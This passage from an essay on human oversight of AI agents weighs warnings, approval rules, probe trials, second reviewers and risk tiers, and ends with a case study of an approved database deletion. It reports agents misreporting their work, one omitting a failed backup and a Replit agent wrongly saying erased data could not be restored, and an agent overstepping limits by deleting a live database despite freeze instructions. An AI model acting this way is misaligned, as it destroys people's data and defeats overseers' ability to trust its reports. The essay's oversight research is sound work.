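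Warnings help if they interrupt people and the agent's work is easy to check. Li and colleagues found that 2.7% of people who saw a static notice correctly identified the agent's deception, compared with 17.2% of those who got an interactive alert. The alert raised the share who noticed any risk from about 6% to 40% among people checking a cover letter, but only from about 8% to 15% among those checking a travel plan. People who missed the deception often trusted the agent more after seeing a warning, because they took it as a sign of a well-made system.

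Letting people write approval rules in advance can weaken their oversight. Participants in Yan's experiment who set their own rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the assistant's unrequested actions than participants who decided on every action separately (95% confidence interval 8 to 32). They mostly set the rule to "ask" and then said yes when asked. For example, 17 of the 29 participants whose rules sent the question back to them let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, compared with 12 of the 34 who decided on every action separately. The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but didn't reliably save time once Yan counted the time spent writing them. Recruitment late in the study added people only to the rules group, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

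Prompts that make people think before they accept an AI system's plan have had mixed results. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with an AI-generated plan and draft. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error. Some participants had to identify the assumptions behind steps in the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some did neither.

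People prompted to look for assumptions accepted faulty work less often than those prompted to consider changes, but they did not do reliably better than people who got no prompt. An adjusted analysis in the paper links the assumptions prompt to lower accuracy, but it also reverses which tasks were hard, so the outcome may have been coded backwards. Participants rated the combination of both prompts as the most helpful, although it was not the most effective, which suggests that asking staff which safeguard they like is a poor way for an employer to choose one.

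### Measures from other fields

Airports have long tested screeners with known-bad items. Threat image projection inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into images of real passengers' bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these fake threats. At many airports, EU rules require screeners whose detection rate falls below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

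The 88% is hardly comparable with the 13.6% of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, because screeners know that fake weapons will appear and their whole job is to look for weapons. Some fakes are also easy to spot. When 51 screeners rated 600 of the images, they judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse.

In experiments, test items have improved detection as well as measuring it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), students searched for rare letters among similar ones. In one experiment with 32 students, adding test displays known to contain a target raised detection in the ordinary displays from 68.0% to 75.6%, with no significant increase in false alarms. The benefit seemed to come mainly from making targets feel more common, and it did not extend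 to a letter that never appeared in the test displays.

A company could copy this by occasionally showing an engineer a fake request to delete live records without a working backup. If she approved it, the software would run nothing and tell her what she had missed. Mitchell and colleagues propose that repeated misses should trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. Anthropic's experiment used a planted command to measure reviewers, but didn't test whether planting more would improve them. Becker's results suggest that the fakes would have to resemble the real dangers closely. The two-letter experiments used about one test for every three ordinary displays. At that rate, an engineer with sixty real requests would also get twenty fake ones.

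Some evidence also supports having people state their own view before they see the advice. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, reviews earlier research in which withholding an AI system's recommendation, or making people commit to a judgment first, reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But three measures meant to force more careful thought did not reduce bias in a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence in psychiatry. In the coin-flip trial, most analysts who stated a preference first still switched when the agent disagreed. Even so, recording the engineer's first answers would let her employer see how often the agent's advice changed them.

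The evidence is weaker for asking reviewers to explain an action back. Asking surgical patients for this kind of explanation raised their comprehension scores by only about three points. Hossain and colleagues found that comprehension rose as unsafe approvals fell, but they varied the information on the screen, so their experiment can't show whether explaining an action improves decisions. It is probably still worth asking for an explanation before a rare, serious action, because a reviewer who can't give one shouldn't approve the action.

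Making people wait before they answer does not cure inattention. Becker and colleagues cite an experiment in which such a delay did not eliminate the extra misses that occur when targets are rare.

### What a second reviewer adds

Suppose a company requires two people to approve a command, and each catches 13.6% of dangerous ones, as Anthropic's testers did. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them refuses is:

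1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 0.254

Together they catch 25.4% of dangerous commands. Matching the classifier's 89% would take about fifteen such reviewers.

The real figure would be lower than 25.4% if the two people tend to miss the same things. Let *r* be the correlation between their catches, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always agree. The combined catch rate is then 0.254 − *r* × 0.136 × 0.864. With *r* = 0.5 it is 19.5%, and with *r* = 1 it is 13.6%, the same as for one person.

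Two reviewers are likely to miss some of the same problems because they find the same commands obvious and read the same description. Each may also relax because the other is checking. Research on visual search doesn't settle how much a second person helps. Becker and colleagues report that having two people search reduced the tendency to miss rare targets in one study but not in another, and that it may be too expensive for routine use.

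Two reviewers also refuse more safe work than one. If each wrongly refuses 3% of safe requests, independently of the other, the pair will block 5.9%. Requiring a second reviewer makes sense for a few irreversible actions, if she looks at different evidence, for example by trying to restore the backup.

### Fewer requests, stricter tests

Companies can't apply all of these tests to every command. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. UT Austin proposes a scale for putting this into practice.

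| Kind of action | Example | Default control |
|---|---|---|
| Only observes | Read a log | Runs automatically with limited access |
| Local and reversible | Edit a working copy of the code | Runs automatically and leaves a record of changes |
| Shared and reversible | Open a draft pull request | Runs and notifies people |
| Consequential outside the system | Send an email or deploy software | A person approves the exact action |
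| Irreversible or destructive | Delete data | Two people approve, or an emergency procedure applies |

An action should rank higher on this scale if it could harm others. An engineer can delete her own scratch files without a colleague's approval, even if she can't get them back. A reversible change to every customer's invoice may need a person's approval, because customers could pay the wrong amount before anyone reverses it. The six criteria also become more demanding as actions rank higher. The company needs little more than a standing permission with a clear scope for a draft pull request, but it needs evidence on all six criteria for deleting customer records.

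A person or program has to sort the actions, and mistakes are dangerous because a misclassified action may never reach a reviewer. Yan tested a language model that sorted agents' tools by what they could do. When Yan simulated a rule forbidding one category of action, the system failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Sending uncertain cases to a person reduced this to 11% but raised the share of harmless tools that the system stopped or queried from 4% to 7%.

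Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval but objects that 11% of the dangerous commands would still get through. In his example, an agent follows a package's instructions to download model files before running its tests, but the download program is malicious and sends out private data. Willison would rather run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause serious harm. That is the better starting point, since an agent with no password for the billing database can't delete a column from it.

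### Would these tests make oversight too slow?

A manager could object that the company bought agents to save time. If every approval involved test questions, a colleague and a fresh check of the backup, agents would spend much of the day waiting, and engineers would look for ways to switch the checks off.

That would happen if the company applied the tests to every request. Suppose, though, that 41 of the billing engineer's 60 requests only read files or run tests, 12 edit her working copy, 4 open draft pull requests, 2 deploy software and 1 deletes live data. Only the deployments and the deletion then need a person. Answering all 60 requests would take her 16 minutes at 16 seconds each, the typical time for a conventional prompt in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Answering three at five minutes each takes her 15 minutes, and a colleague spends another five on the deletion. The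 total is 20 minutes, and the engineer gets 57 fewer interruptions.

Some delays will remain, and an agent working overnight may have to wait until morning to delete something. According to UT Austin's lecture, software should never treat an unavailable person as having agreed, and emergencies should have a separate procedure with stronger identity checks, more detailed records and a review afterwards.

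Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a company should drop time-consuming measures that don't help, such as a test question that catches nothing. But if it can't spare five minutes to review a deletion affecting every customer, it shouldn't record an approval given in four seconds as human authorisation.

### The verdict on the billing database

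| Criterion | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | She could change the database, but her employer decides whether she may delete customer data | Passes if her employer had allowed it |
| Ability | She knew databases and could probably have explained the deletion | Probably passes |
| Information | She had only the agent's word about the backup, and it omitted the failure | Fails |
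| Judgment | Nobody pressed her, but after fifty-nine requests she followed the recommendation in four seconds | Probably fails |
| Refusal | She could have said no, and waiting would have cost little | Passes |
| Scope | The request named one column in one database | Passes, but nothing tied the approval to a working backup |

If her employer had never authorized her to approve deletions of customer data, the approval was void. Assuming she had that authority, the approval was voidable, because she gave it without knowing a fact that would almost certainly have changed a competent engineer's answer. It was not void, because a company can legitimately delete a column and she did agree to the deletion.

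The approval was invalid because she didn't know the backup had failed, and it would have been invalid even if nobody had ever needed the column again. If she had known about the failed backup and gone ahead anyway, the approval would have been valid but mistaken.

The billing software should have checked whether the backup had worked before it showed the engineer anything. Anthropic's classifier already does something similar for code, since it receives the current state of the files before a command that could discard unsaved work. After finding that the backup had failed, the billing software should have blocked the deletion and told the agent why. If it couldn't find out whether the backup had worked, it should have said so instead of relying on the agent's assurance.

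The agent could then have made a new backup and tried the deletion on a copy. The next morning, the engineer and a colleague would each have seen the exact command, the backup's status and the trial result, and recorded an answer before reading the agent's recommendation. Their approval would have covered only that command and expired after a few minutes, and the software would have checked the backup again just before running the command. Better still, the company could have hidden the column for a month and deleted it only if nothing broke.

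After the deletion, the company should stop the agent's other work on the database, preserve the records and find out what it can restore. It shouldn't rely on the agent for the answer. UT Austin's lecture describes how, in July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit erased a live database with records of about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, despite repeated instructions to freeze the code. The agent said the data couldn't be restored, but restoring it worked.

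The employer, not the engineer, should then decide whether to set the approval aside. It should mark the approval as defective in the log, tell the customers if their records are gone, and exclude the approval from any data it uses to train agents or judge their reliability. It shouldn't defend the approval just to have someone to blame. If it later finds that nobody needs the column, it can accept the deletion now that it knows the facts, but the log should record that as a new decision, with its own date and the name of the person who made it.
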